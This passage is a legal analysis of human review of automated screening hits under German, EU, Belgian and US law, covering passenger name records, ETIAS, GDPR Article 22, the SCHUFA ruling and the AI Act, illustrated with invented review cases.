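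The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) rejected this view and partly abandoned the court's 2008 position. By five votes to two, the judges held that the police interfere with the rights of every driver whose plate they scan, even if the scan produces no hit. The police deliberately scan every car because the system would not work otherwise, and a driver without a hit can continue unhindered only because the check found nothing on file. The judges distinguished speed cameras, which record a plate only after the driver has broken a rule.

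Because the scan's result does not affect whether there is an interference, the officer's correction does not either. The correction could still affect how serious the interference is, but the judges did not rely on it for that. They did give weight to the fact that the system deletes most drivers' data within seconds and nobody learns of it. This does not apply to a driver whose plate the software has misread, because an officer then sees the image. The police must delete misreadings as soon as they establish that the plate is not the one they want, but this rule governs data handling and does not justify the scanning.

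To justify scanning, the Bundesverfassungsgericht required an objective and limited reason for each operation, such as a specific danger, and an aim of at least considerable weight. The police may use only the parts of their wanted lists that are relevant to that aim, and they must document why they decided to scan. A general wish to find wanted people is not enough, but the judges said a law could allow scanning where such people are specifically more likely to be found.

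That last condition is about the base rate, although the judges did not use the term. The German court tries to ensure that the police scan where hits are more likely to be right. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice accepted screening all passengers and relied on safeguards to limit the damage from false hits. The German approach has exceptions, such as letting the police scan without specific grounds within 30 kilometres of the border to make up for the end of border checks between EU countries.

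The importance of the 2018 change of position is open to dispute. Verfassungsblog's *Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (2019) argues that the scanning now counts as considerably more intrusive, but that this has little effect on the consequences. Most of the Bavarian rules survived. The judges objected mainly to scanning for minor purposes, to scanning on through roads anywhere in the state, and to the lack of a duty to document the reasons.

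### Police data analysis and bulk interception

In February 2023 the German court struck down provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and link their own databases. Police in Hesse used a platform built on software from the US company Palantir. The court held that such analysis is a separate interference from the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge about people. The seriousness of the interference depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The risk of errors and discrimination makes it more serious, as does the use of software that itself rates how dangerous a person is.

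The law in Hesse failed the proportionality test even though police officers read the platform's results themselves. It could have passed if the statute had limited the data and methods, or had set a higher threshold of danger before the police could use the software. Checking the results afterwards therefore neither reduced the interference nor justified it. But the judges' concern about software that rates people suggests that a law can make the interference less serious if it allows only officers to make those assessments from the start.

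The European Court of Human Rights took another view of the human role in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. The court described bulk interception as a process that interferes more with privacy at each stage. An agency first collects communications in bulk and immediately discards some of them, which is not a particularly significant interference. It then searches the rest with selectors, such as email addresses. An analyst examines the results, and the agency may keep or share them. The need for safeguards is greatest towards the end, when someone analyses information about a particular person or reads what that person wrote.

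Human examination therefore increases the interference in this case, partly because an analyst who opens an intercepted email learns far more than an officer who compares a photograph with a number plate. Another reason is that the analyst is looking for intelligence, while an officer who re-examines a hit is supposed to be looking for mistakes. In practice one person may look for intelligence and check for mistakes at the same time, since nobody can tell whether a message is relevant without reading it.

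The British rules required analysts to record why they needed access to material, and why access was proportionate, before they examined it. The Court still found a violation of the right to private life, because the main failings came earlier in the process. A government minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not have to specify the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to identifiable individuals did not need prior approval.

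## What the reviewer must do

The PNR Directive covers the officer's check of a hit in two short paragraphs. Most of the detail comes from the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, which national courts and legislatures had to put into practice.

### From hit to match

Under Article 6(5) of the directive, the passenger information unit that runs the screening also reviews each hit. Article 6(6) allows it to send results to the police only case by case, so the police should never see the computer's full list. The CJEU calls the computer's result a "hit", which becomes a "match" if the review shows that an authority needs to act.

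The officer's decision also affects the passenger's data. If the unit passes nothing on, the police can still request the booking later, but only if new circumstances justify it. If the officer confirms the hit, the unit may have grounds to keep the data for up to five years instead of the usual six months. A match cannot restrict an EU citizen's right to enter another member state beyond what free-movement law allows.

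The Belgian Constitutional Court (2023) described Belgium's unit as part of the interior ministry, with reviewers seconded from the police, customs, and the civilian and military intelligence services. Reviewers need at least three years of relevant experience and a security clearance, and they answer only to the head of the unit during the secondment. Each hit is visible only to the service it concerns, and that service's secondee reviews it. If several services confirm hits on the same booking, the system notifies them all.

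A customs officer is probably the best person to judge a customs hit, but may be reluctant to reject one that customs colleagues want to pursue. The Belgian court found the arrangement proportionate, relying on the seconded officers' expertise and the unit's chain of command.

Belgian reviewers have 24 hours to confirm a hit after the computer reports it. That can be too long to help the police, because airlines send their final data when boarding closes and many flights land within two or three hours. The unit isn't allowed to pass on a case until the review is finished, so a slow review can't in itself lead to a passenger's arrest. But the police may miss their chance to meet the passenger at the gate, which puts pressure on the reviewer to decide quickly.

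A match doesn't oblige the police to act. They may search or arrest the passenger, or take no active step for now. For 24 hours after confirming a hit, the Belgian unit may examine the passenger's other stored bookings and any related records of people on the same journey. If the officer confirms a false hit, the passenger's travelling companions may therefore come under scrutiny too.

### The rules that the Court added

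Article 6(5) specifies what officers must decide but not how. In paragraphs 202 to 212 of the judgment, the CJEU interpreted the directive as requiring much more, mainly because of the large number of false hits.

Each country must set clear and precise rules to guide the officers' analysis, so that the unit treats similar cases alike. The unit must also have objective review criteria, which are different from the pre-established criteria that the computer applies. For example, the computer might select passengers who paid in a certain way, and an officer applying a review criterion might then check whether an employer bought the ticket.

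The review criteria must help the officer decide whether, and to what extent, the hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening discriminated. The unit must not share the result if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion or if there is reason to believe that the processing leads to discriminatory results.

The officer also has to check that the directive covers the suspected offence. A maximum sentence of three years isn't conclusive because some ordinary offences carry one, so the European Data Protection Board wants units to consider other features of the offence too. The offence must also have at least an indirect link with air travel, for example because the offender flew somewhere to prepare it or to escape prosecution. The Board requires facts and evidence of this link and rejects a police officer's "purely subjective expectation".

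The CJEU also required units to document all processing in the advance assessment, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. The police must make sure that both the automated processing and the review were lawful. If the two results conflict, the police must prefer the reviewing officer's.

The Court held that units, data protection officers and supervisory authorities must have enough staff and equipment for their checks. It did not set a minimum time per hit or a maximum caseload. The German unit's cases averaged almost 680 a day in 2025.

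### Why the criteria may not rewrite themselves

The directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this term excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review.

Suppose a program gives a booking three points for a late purchase and one point for a particular departure city, and flags passengers who reach five. After a run of arrests, a self-learning version raises the city's score to three. A booking with both features that was not flagged on Monday is flagged on Friday, although nobody at the unit decided that it should be, and the officers' guidance may still describe Monday's criteria.

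The Court was also concerned that it might be impossible to find out why such a program produced a particular hit, which could make the human review redundant. An officer dismisses a hit by finding an innocent explanation for the features that caused it. If the officer can't tell which features those were, they can either assess the whole booking from scratch, with no help from the hit, or trust the program without any real review.

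An opaque program causes a similar problem in court. A passenger who suspects discrimination needs to know what the program took into account, and the judge needs to see the criteria as they stood on the day of the hit. If neither can find out, the passenger may lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

These two concerns apply to overlapping but different sets of systems. Engineers could train a model on past cases and then freeze it, with officials approving each new version. Its criteria would not change on their own, so they would arguably be "pre-determined". But the model could be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. The unit would still need to give its officers an intelligible reason for each hit, or the review would fail for the reasons the Court gave. The Belgian Constitutional Court repeated the ban on self-learning systems but did not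 settle whether a frozen model is lawful.

The CJEU requires units to use past results in their regular reviews of the criteria to reduce false hits as far as possible, but people have to make any changes to the criteria.

### A hit on travel criteria, worked through

The following case is invented, but its rule uses the kinds of features that Belgian legislators cited as examples when they introduced the system: country of departure, means of payment and booking date.

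A unit knows of several couriers who have brought cocaine from São Paulo to Brussels. It writes a rule for that route, flagging anyone who booked less than 48 hours before departure, paid with someone else's card, is staying three nights or fewer, and has checked in at least two bags. The CJEU requires criteria to consider exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, so the rule excludes passengers with high frequent-flyer status. Rui Tavares meets all four conditions and has no such status. The hit appears when boarding closes, about twelve hours before the plane lands.

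The officer first checks the record. The two bags might belong to several people who share a booking, or the card might be the travel agency's. If so, Mr Tavares only appeared to fit the rule, and the officer can dismiss the hit. The offence is easier to check, because drug trafficking is on the directive's list and the Court gave it as an example of a crime likely to have a direct link with air travel.

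If the record is accurate, the officer must look for another explanation. The billing address belongs to a firm that makes packaging machines, and Mr Tavares used a company email address. A technician on an urgent repair would book late, fly on the employer's card, stay briefly and bring heavy tools. One ordinary job explains all four features that looked like separate warning signs. An officer who only confirmed that each condition was met would have missed that explanation.

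If the card were on a list of stolen cards, the officer would have evidence about this booking, not just about people who travel in a similar way. That still wouldn't prove that Mr Tavares was a criminal. When the Commission proposed the directive, it described a network that used trafficking victims to smuggle drugs, with tickets bought on stolen credit cards. The officer should therefore tell the police what the evidence is, and leave open whether Mr Tavares is an offender or a victim.

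The hardest case is when the card belongs to a private person with a different surname and the officer finds nothing else. It might be a partner's card or a smuggler's. The unit needs something that could support a reasonable suspicion before it passes on the case, and the lack of an innocent explanation is not enough. The police might argue that fitting the rule is enough, because the Court requires criteria to target people who might be reasonably suspected. But if fitting the rule were always enough, every accurate hit would survive the review and the officer would have little left to decide.

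The officer should also ask whether the same booking would lead to the same decision if the passenger had a different name and nationality. If the employer's card explains one technician's trip, it should also explain the same trip by a technician with another name and nationality.

A useful record of the technician's case might look like this:

| Entry | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Hit | Courier rule, version 3; all four conditions met |
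| Offence | Drug trafficking; direct link with air travel |
| Checks | Luggage, payment, contact details, alerts on people and objects |
| Findings | Employer's card and email address; no alerts |
| Discrimination | No use of name or nationality; hit added to the totals for this rule |
| Decision | Dismissed after 35 minutes; nothing sent to the police |
| Reviewer | Staff number, date and time |

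Belgian law requires less than this. The logs it requires must make it possible to identify who consulted which data, when and for what purpose. Such a log could show that an officer confirmed a hit one minute after opening it, which would be a warning sign. But it need not contain the officer's reasons, which a supervisor needs to judge whether a correct decision was well reasoned or lucky.

The reasons also matter because the log may outlast the booking. According to the European Data Protection Board, units must delete most passengers' data after six months but keep records of their processing for five years. An auditor can learn little from a log that gives only the number of a deleted booking. Including more facts would make the decision easier to check, but would also keep details about an innocent person for longer. The directive limits this harm by allowing units to use the records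 only for purposes such as auditing, verification and data security.

A record of a dismissed hit can also help a passenger like Ms Ferreira. The Belgian unit may keep the negative result for as long as it holds the original booking, to avoid repeating the mistake. But if the unit deletes her booking after six months and she flies only once a year, an officer may have to clear her again each time.

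### What the passenger can find out

If the police act on a match, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether to go to court. The passenger does not necessarily have to see the criteria themselves at this stage. The CJEU applied the same rule to the review criteria.

The police might tell Mr Tavares that the program looked at how and when someone bought his ticket, and that an officer then checked the payment and luggage. They could withhold the 48-hour limit, because knowing it would help smugglers avoid the rule. But if they also withheld the departure city, he could not know that the rule might disadvantage people from Brazil. The European Data Protection Board recommended clear and precise regulations on what authorities may withhold, with procedural safeguards.

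Passengers rarely learn that the unit dismissed a hit on them, so supervisors have to check most of the reviews decided in passengers' favour.

### Discrimination within the review

The CJEU tasked reviewers with excluding discriminatory results. Critics argue that the court did not assess the risks of discrimination closely enough. Human review also creates some risks of discrimination.

The booking shows the officer the passenger's name and sometimes their nationality, which can hint at an ethnic origin or religion that the computer's criteria may not use. These details can influence how the officer judges whether an innocent explanation is believable. For example, the officer might accept the employer's card as sufficient for one technician but look for more evidence about another.

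Indirect discrimination is even harder to find in a single file. Suppose a rule produces 1,000 hits a year, and 600 concern people of one ethnic origin, who make up a fifth of the passengers on the route. Every hit may fit the rule, and an officer who reviews ten a day may never notice the pattern. Someone has to count the hits in each group and compare how often they lead to evidence of a crime.

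The directive makes this difficult because it prohibits processing booking data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, so the unit can't record ethnic origin from the bookings and compare the results. It could count nationalities instead, which are not on the list of prohibited characteristics, but that would miss discrimination against a country's own ethnic minorities.

The judgment partly addresses the limits of individual review. The Court wants uniform rules for reviewers, and it gave data protection officers access to the criteria and databases, which supervisory authorities can also audit. These officers and authorities can examine many hits together, which an individual reviewer usually can't. The Court also told units to focus on how people prepare for and make their journeys, not on who they are, and it prohibited neutral-looking criteria that put people with a protected characteristic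 at a particular disadvantage.

These safeguards should help most with discriminatory rules, which auditors can read and test. An officer's prejudice is harder to prove, particularly if the log contains no reasons. Auditors could compare the share of similar hits that each officer passes on, or give several officers the same booking under different names. Neither the directive nor the judgment expressly requires these tests.

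The Court requires authorities to enter people in the databases on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. But an officer who checks whether Ms Ferreira is the wanted woman may not know why another agency issued the alert. The review therefore does little to answer EDRi's objection that police databases reflect discriminatory policing.

### How Belgium applied the judgment

The Belgian Constitutional Court, which had referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, gave its own ruling in October 2023. It annulled several parts of the national law, according to the press release on *Judgment 131/2023* (2023). One part had let authorities use passenger data to monitor activities of interest to the intelligence services. Others had let prosecutors and intelligence services search stored bookings without approval from an independent body.

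The court left the provisions on the review of hits in place. The statute required the unit to confirm each hit within 24 hours, and the court accepted this as the individual review required by the directive. It also interpreted the statute as requiring clear rules, uniform practice and a check that the hit concerns someone who may really be involved in serious crime. The court left it to the unit to meet these requirements.

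The CJEU ruled that member states must lay down clear and precise rules, but Belgium's way of carrying out that ruling is weak. The statute set a deadline, the court supplied the principles, and the unit had to write the guidance for its own officers. Internal guidance can be detailed and easy to update, but passengers will struggle to challenge review criteria that only the unit has seen.

The Belgian parliament did not write these requirements into law at its next opportunity. Verherstraeten, Rigot and colleagues (2024), in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 25 décembre 2016*, proposed new articles to replace the annulled ones. The sponsors said that the unit was already applying the courts' interpretations of the remaining provisions, but in the same sentence they wrote that it "will establish" new procedures and update its existing ones (translated). They also argued that the terrorist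 threat justified keeping all passengers' data for up to five years for the time being, so a dismissed hit would not necessarily lead to earlier deletion.

The amended law dates from May 2024. In its *Avis n° 107/2025* (2025), the Autorité de protection des données, a data protection authority, objected that parliament had not consulted it. The government replied that a parliamentary committee had skipped the consultation because the bill was urgent. The authority pointed out that it must deliver urgent opinions within five working days.

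The Autorité de protection des données has no power over the passenger unit's processing, so its opinion did not assess how officers review hits. Its main concern was later searches of stored bookings. Under the amended law, an investigating judge must approve a prosecutor's request for such a search. The authority asked whether the same judge might then lead the criminal investigation, which would conflict with the CJEU's requirement of an independent check. The government cited a Belgian ruling on communications data, but the authority found this did not answer the question.

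A list of qualifying offences could also make the reviewers' work easier. In *Fixation des cadres de référence* (2025), the Belgian Council of Ministers announced a draft decree listing the Belgian offences that correspond to those in the directive. An officer could then compare the offence in an alert with the list instead of working out each time whether it qualifies. The list won't help when the alert doesn't name the offence clearly, and the decree was still a draft when the data protection authority examined it in October 2025.

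### The position across the EU in 2025 and 2026

In November 2022, soon after the judgment, members of the European Parliament worried that some countries were trying to get around it, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. The Commission told them that governments wanted to comply.

In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board found that some countries had started to adapt but that there was "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It urged countries to change their laws and daily practice, and warned that national authorities could take action if they did not. The finding covers the whole judgment, including the limits on storage and on flights within the EU, so it doesn't show how many units lack proper review criteria. The Board's July 2026 version of the statement only corrected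 a footnote.

The directive is being evaluated, according to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page. heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* reported that the evaluation was expected in the summer of 2026 and could lead to new legislation. Many governments want to extend travel screening to ferries, long-distance coaches and international trains, according to an internal document from Denmark's presidency of the EU Council. Belgium's law already covers trains and buses as well as flights.

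Some governments also want to use the data for border management and migration control. That would change the reviewer's task, because an officer must currently dismiss a hit that points only to an immigration offence outside the directive's scope. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch, which published the document, warned that this would deliberately circumvent the courts' rulings. The change would also require new review criteria, and the Board still doubts that countries have properly applied the existing judgment.

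## How much a hit may count in the decision

After a reviewer has looked at a hit, someone must still decide whether to act on it. Several laws limit how much that decision may rely on the computer's output, and the limits differ.

Suppose an officer, Marta Duarte, approves every hit that reaches her desk. She can reject hits but never does, and she spends about twenty seconds on each. She approves the false hit on Ms Ferreira, whom the border police then hold for three hours. Whether the police acted lawfully depends on the wording of the rule.

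### "Solely" and "solely and decisively"

The most common wording bars decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It appears in the PNR Directive, the GDPR and the EU's directive on data protection in policing. Read literally, it doesn't help Ms Ferreira, because a person approved the hit.

Data protection authorities reject this reading. WP29, the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, advised in its 2017 guidelines on the GDPR that an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and have some actual influence on the result. Ms Duarte has the authority to change the decision, but she has no influence on the result.

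When targets are so rare that a careful reviewer would reject nearly every hit, it is hard to believe that a reviewer approves them all because the computer is always right, as her superiors might claim.

The Court of Justice uses a different phrase, holding in Opinion 1/15 and again in *La Quadrature du Net* that an adverse measure may not be based "solely and decisively" on the result of automated processing. Read literally, "and decisively" adds nothing, because a sole basis is always decisive. The better reading is that the measure needs some support besides the hit. The Court used the phrase in explaining why a person must re-examine each hit, and re-examination would be pointless if the officer could find no other support and act anyway.

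One way to apply this is to disregard the hit and ask whether the rest of the file would justify the measure. If the hit came from a wanted person's name, the arrest warrant and the officer's own comparison of the passport details remain, but if it came from travel criteria, only the officer's findings remain.

The choice of wording matters most for an officer who is more careful than Ms Duarte but still relies on the computer:

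| What the officer does | "Solely", read literally | "Solely", with real human influence required | "Solely and decisively" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every hit | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Reads each record, rejects some hits, and keeps others only because they fit the rule | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |
| Keeps a hit because of other evidence | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

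The Court's rule also covers more kinds of action, such as closer surveillance that changes nothing in a passenger's legal position.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the rule for the police

The GDPR applies to companies and to most public bodies, such as benefit and tax offices. Article 22, quoted in full in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

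Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble adds that these should include human intervention, but a recital isn't binding by itself.

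When police in the European Union deal with crime, they follow a separate law, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), or the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 tells governments to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on someone or significantly affect them. Unlike Article 22, it specifies that the legal effect must be adverse, so a computer may clear people by itself. It also has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Legislation can still authorise a fully automated decision if it includes appropriate safeguards, with at least a right to obtain human intervention.

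On that wording, a country could let a computer order Ms Ferreira's detention and offer her a human review the next morning. The Court's requirement that a person re-examine a hit before the measure would still prohibit this, because it comes from the Charter, which an ordinary statute can't override.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. EDRi welcomed the removal of this change from the governments' draft compromise in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). In June, iubenda, a company that sells compliance software, reported in *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament on the GDPR amendments had not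 begun and that Parliament expected an impact study in October. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording in December 2026.

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has replaced its copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles generally make it easier to take automated decisions. But they define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which would probably include Ms Duarte's approvals.

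### When a score is already the decision

The EU's leading judgment on the word "solely" is about a bank loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

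The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain the score but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the most important finding, that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. This removed the weakness that Bygrave had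 found in the 1995 directive. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, and the Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

The judgment changes what evidence a court needs. The judges in Luxembourg looked at what usually happened after a low score, not at whether a bank clerk had opened OQ's file or thought about it. An authority's records could supply the same kind of evidence about Ms Duarte, since a year of approvals without a rejection would show that the computer's hits determined the outcome.

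A high approval rate is only a warning sign that reviewers may not be checking hits carefully. If most hits are right, reviewers should approve most of them, so the rate gives little evidence of how carefully they work. An auditor could test this by planting hits known to be false and counting how many the reviewers approve.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to police work. The Court was interpreting the GDPR, in a case where one company calculated the score and another acted on it. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses the same word, "solely", so the argument should apply there too, but the Court did not decide that. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a German lawyer's summary, describes the test as whether the other party's conduct "depends decisively" on the score. That is close to the Court's wording on screening,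 and Thomas von Danwitz, the judge rapporteur in both passenger data cases, was one of the five judges who decided OQ's case.

### ETIAS: two checks and some compulsory refusals

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who don't need a visa to visit Europe. If Ms Ferreira travels on a Canadian passport, she will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 before her trip. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240*, a computer then compares her answers with police and border databases, a watchlist of suspected terrorists and serious criminals, and a set of risk indicators. If the computer finds nothing, it issues the authorisation automatically, but only an officer can refuse an application.

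A hit goes first to the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex. Its staff have 12 hours to check whether the data really match. If the alert is for another Ana Ferreira and there are no other hits, they delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation.

If the data match, or if doubts remain about her identity, the application goes to a national unit in one of the participating countries. How much freedom its officer has depends on the hit, as the ETIAS regulation and its 2021 amendment set out:

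| Source of the hit | What the national unit must do |
|---|---|
| Travel document reported lost or stolen in the SIS | Refuse |
| SIS alert refusing entry and stay | Refuse |
| Travel document reported lost or stolen to Interpol | Assess the risk, then decide |
| SIS alert for arrest, earlier overstay or refusal, or Europol data | Assess the risk, then decide |
| Watchlist | Assess the security risk, then decide |
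| Risk indicators | Assess the person individually; never decide automatically |

Under the first two rows, Ms Duarte is following the law if she works in a national unit and refuses everyone with a confirmed refusal alert, because legislators made the hit decisive. This can be defended because a person has checked the identity and an authority has already decided to ban the traveller. But if that ban was a mistake, the officer can't correct it by issuing the authorisation. The traveller has to appeal or get the authority behind the ban to withdraw the alert.

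Refusal is compulsory if a passport is reported stolen in the SIS, but a report in Interpol's database leads only to an assessment. The regulation's articles don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that governments outside Europe can report documents to Interpol, and some have cancelled the passports of their opponents abroad.

The country that supplied the data behind a hit also gives an opinion on the application. If that opinion is negative, the national unit must refuse, whatever its own reviewer concludes. No reply within 60 hours counts as approval. If Europol, the EU's police agency, gives a negative opinion, the unit can still issue the authorisation, but it must record its reasons.

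The strictest rule on human judgment concerns the risk indicators. The regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* describes them as an algorithm for profiling. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and type of job. It may not be based only on sex or only on age, but no such limit applies to nationality. These indicators describe travellers' personal characteristics, although the CJEU told passenger information units to focus on how people travel.

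Suppose an indicator selects men in their twenties from a certain city who work in restaurants, and a young waiter there applies to visit a cousin in Porto. The Central Unit's check hardly helps him, because the computer has compared the indicator with his own answers and he does fit it. The outcome depends on the national unit, whose officer can ask him for documents, which he has ten days to send, and in exceptional cases can invite him to an interview. He can therefore explain himself before the decision, which an airline passenger usually can't do.

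If Ms Duarte refused him and everyone else who fitted the indicator, she would break the ban on automatic decisions. She might also make the indicator look better than it is, because the Commission defines the risks partly from statistics on groups with unusually high rates of refused authorisations. Her refusals would raise the rate for young men from that city, which could then help to justify keeping the indicator.

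Such a habit should be visible in the records. For every assessment, the system logs the time, the data behind the hit and the staff member, who must also write down the reasons for the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021) extended this record-keeping to the Central Unit's first check.

The same amendment weakened other parts of the check. The Central Unit no longer examines watchlist hits, which go straight to a national unit. A partial match now counts as a hit, which may produce more false hits. The Central Unit must report regularly on false hits, but only on those from databases. The EDPS (2021), the EU's data protection supervisor, wanted the risk indicators to wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible, but it will be difficult to know whether they do without figures on the false hits they produce.

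None of this has been tried on real travellers yet. In August 2026, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the EU promises on its travel website to announce the start date several months ahead. It had still not announced a date on 17 October, when Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, called a launch in 2026 unlikely, so the system is not operating in December.

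### Two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of these rules by requiring a second reviewer. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as using software to compare faces on a station's cameras with a database of photographs. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

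Whether the reviewers work separately makes a large difference to the results. In the Canadian example, a single reviewer left 1,400 false hits and 144 true ones. If a second reviewer is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes, only 70 false hits and about 130 true ones remain. The share of correct hits rises from 9% to 65%, but 14 more targets are missed. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the results don't improve.

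Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between, since they look at the same blurred image and may make the same mistake. The Act doesn't expressly require the authority to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. Its preamble allows one of the two reviewers to be the person operating the system, and suggests that an automatic log of both verifications could be enough, though that log would look complete even if both officers reviewed the hit as Ms Duarte did.

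A wide exception also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the requirement for a second reviewer in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The two-person rule, one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an omnibus law separate from the stalled one on the GDPR. Two parliamentary committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier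 date applies to biometric identification.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned most live face recognition by the police in public places. The police may still use it to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Even then, no decision with an adverse legal effect may be based solely on the software's output. A similar rule for searches of recorded footage is among the postponed duties, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive already covers such decisions.

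### The American rule on benefit matches

The United States enacted a detailed duty to check computer matches in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, almost thirty years before Opinion 1/15. The Act applies when agencies compare databases to find out whether people qualify for federal benefits or owe money to a benefit programme. It also covers comparisons of federal payroll and personnel records.

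Before an agency cuts someone's benefits or takes other adverse action because of a match, it must independently verify the information, send the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them, and then wait until the time for a reply has passed. That period is 30 days unless the programme's own rules set another.

To verify a match under the Act, the agency must investigate and confirm the specific facts on which it wants to act, including the amount of any income or asset, whether the person could use it, and when they had it. Suppose a match shows that a man on disability benefits has $40,000 in the bank, but the account belongs to his aunt, who added his name so that he could pay her bills. His name, the bank and the balance are all correct, so an officer would cut his benefits unless they also checked whether the money was his to spend.

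Ms Duarte would fail this test no matter how the Act defined an automated decision, because she has investigated nothing. But the main question under the American Act is where the confirming facts come from, and unlike the Court of Justice, the Act doesn't expressly require a person to check the hit. An agency might therefore argue that searching a second, independent database is enough.

Agencies also need a written agreement for each matching programme. The agreement must describe the records, the expected savings, and the procedures for notice and verification. It can last up to 18 months and may be extended by a year. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of its senior officials, must approve it.

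The Act has substantial exceptions. The board can waive verification if the data only identify people and show what benefits another agency paid them, and there is high confidence that the data are accurate. An agency can act before the notice period ends if waiting could endanger public health or safety. The Act does not cover some tax matches, security clearance checks and statistical research. It also does not cover matches that criminal law enforcement agencies run to gather evidence against named people already under investigation. In 2016 Congress exempted inspectors general, who look for fraud inside federal agencies. It has also allowed officials to waive the written agreement for Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks payments against sources such as death records.

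The Act's coverage is limited by the purpose of the match. This became more important in March 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" and share more data. In June the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up to cut federal spending, use Social Security records while a privacy lawsuit continued. That dispute was about who could see the data, while the rules on verification and notice matter only if an agency later acts against someone because of a match.

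Also in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a system that benefit offices use to check applicants' immigration status. The expansion let states upload voter lists in bulk and search them by Social Security number. Registering to vote is not a federal benefit, so such a search may fall outside the 1988 Act. The League of Women Voters sued the department in September, arguing that the expansion violated the Privacy Act of 1974, which the 1988 Act amended.

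Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one voter in 6,600. Counties then wrote to the flagged voters, who had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. In Travis County, officials found that about a quarter of the flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered at a driver's licence office, Votebeat reported. The letters gave voters the notice and waiting time that the 1988 Act requires for benefits, but if a county did not verify the match first, a citizen who missed the letter could lose their registration.

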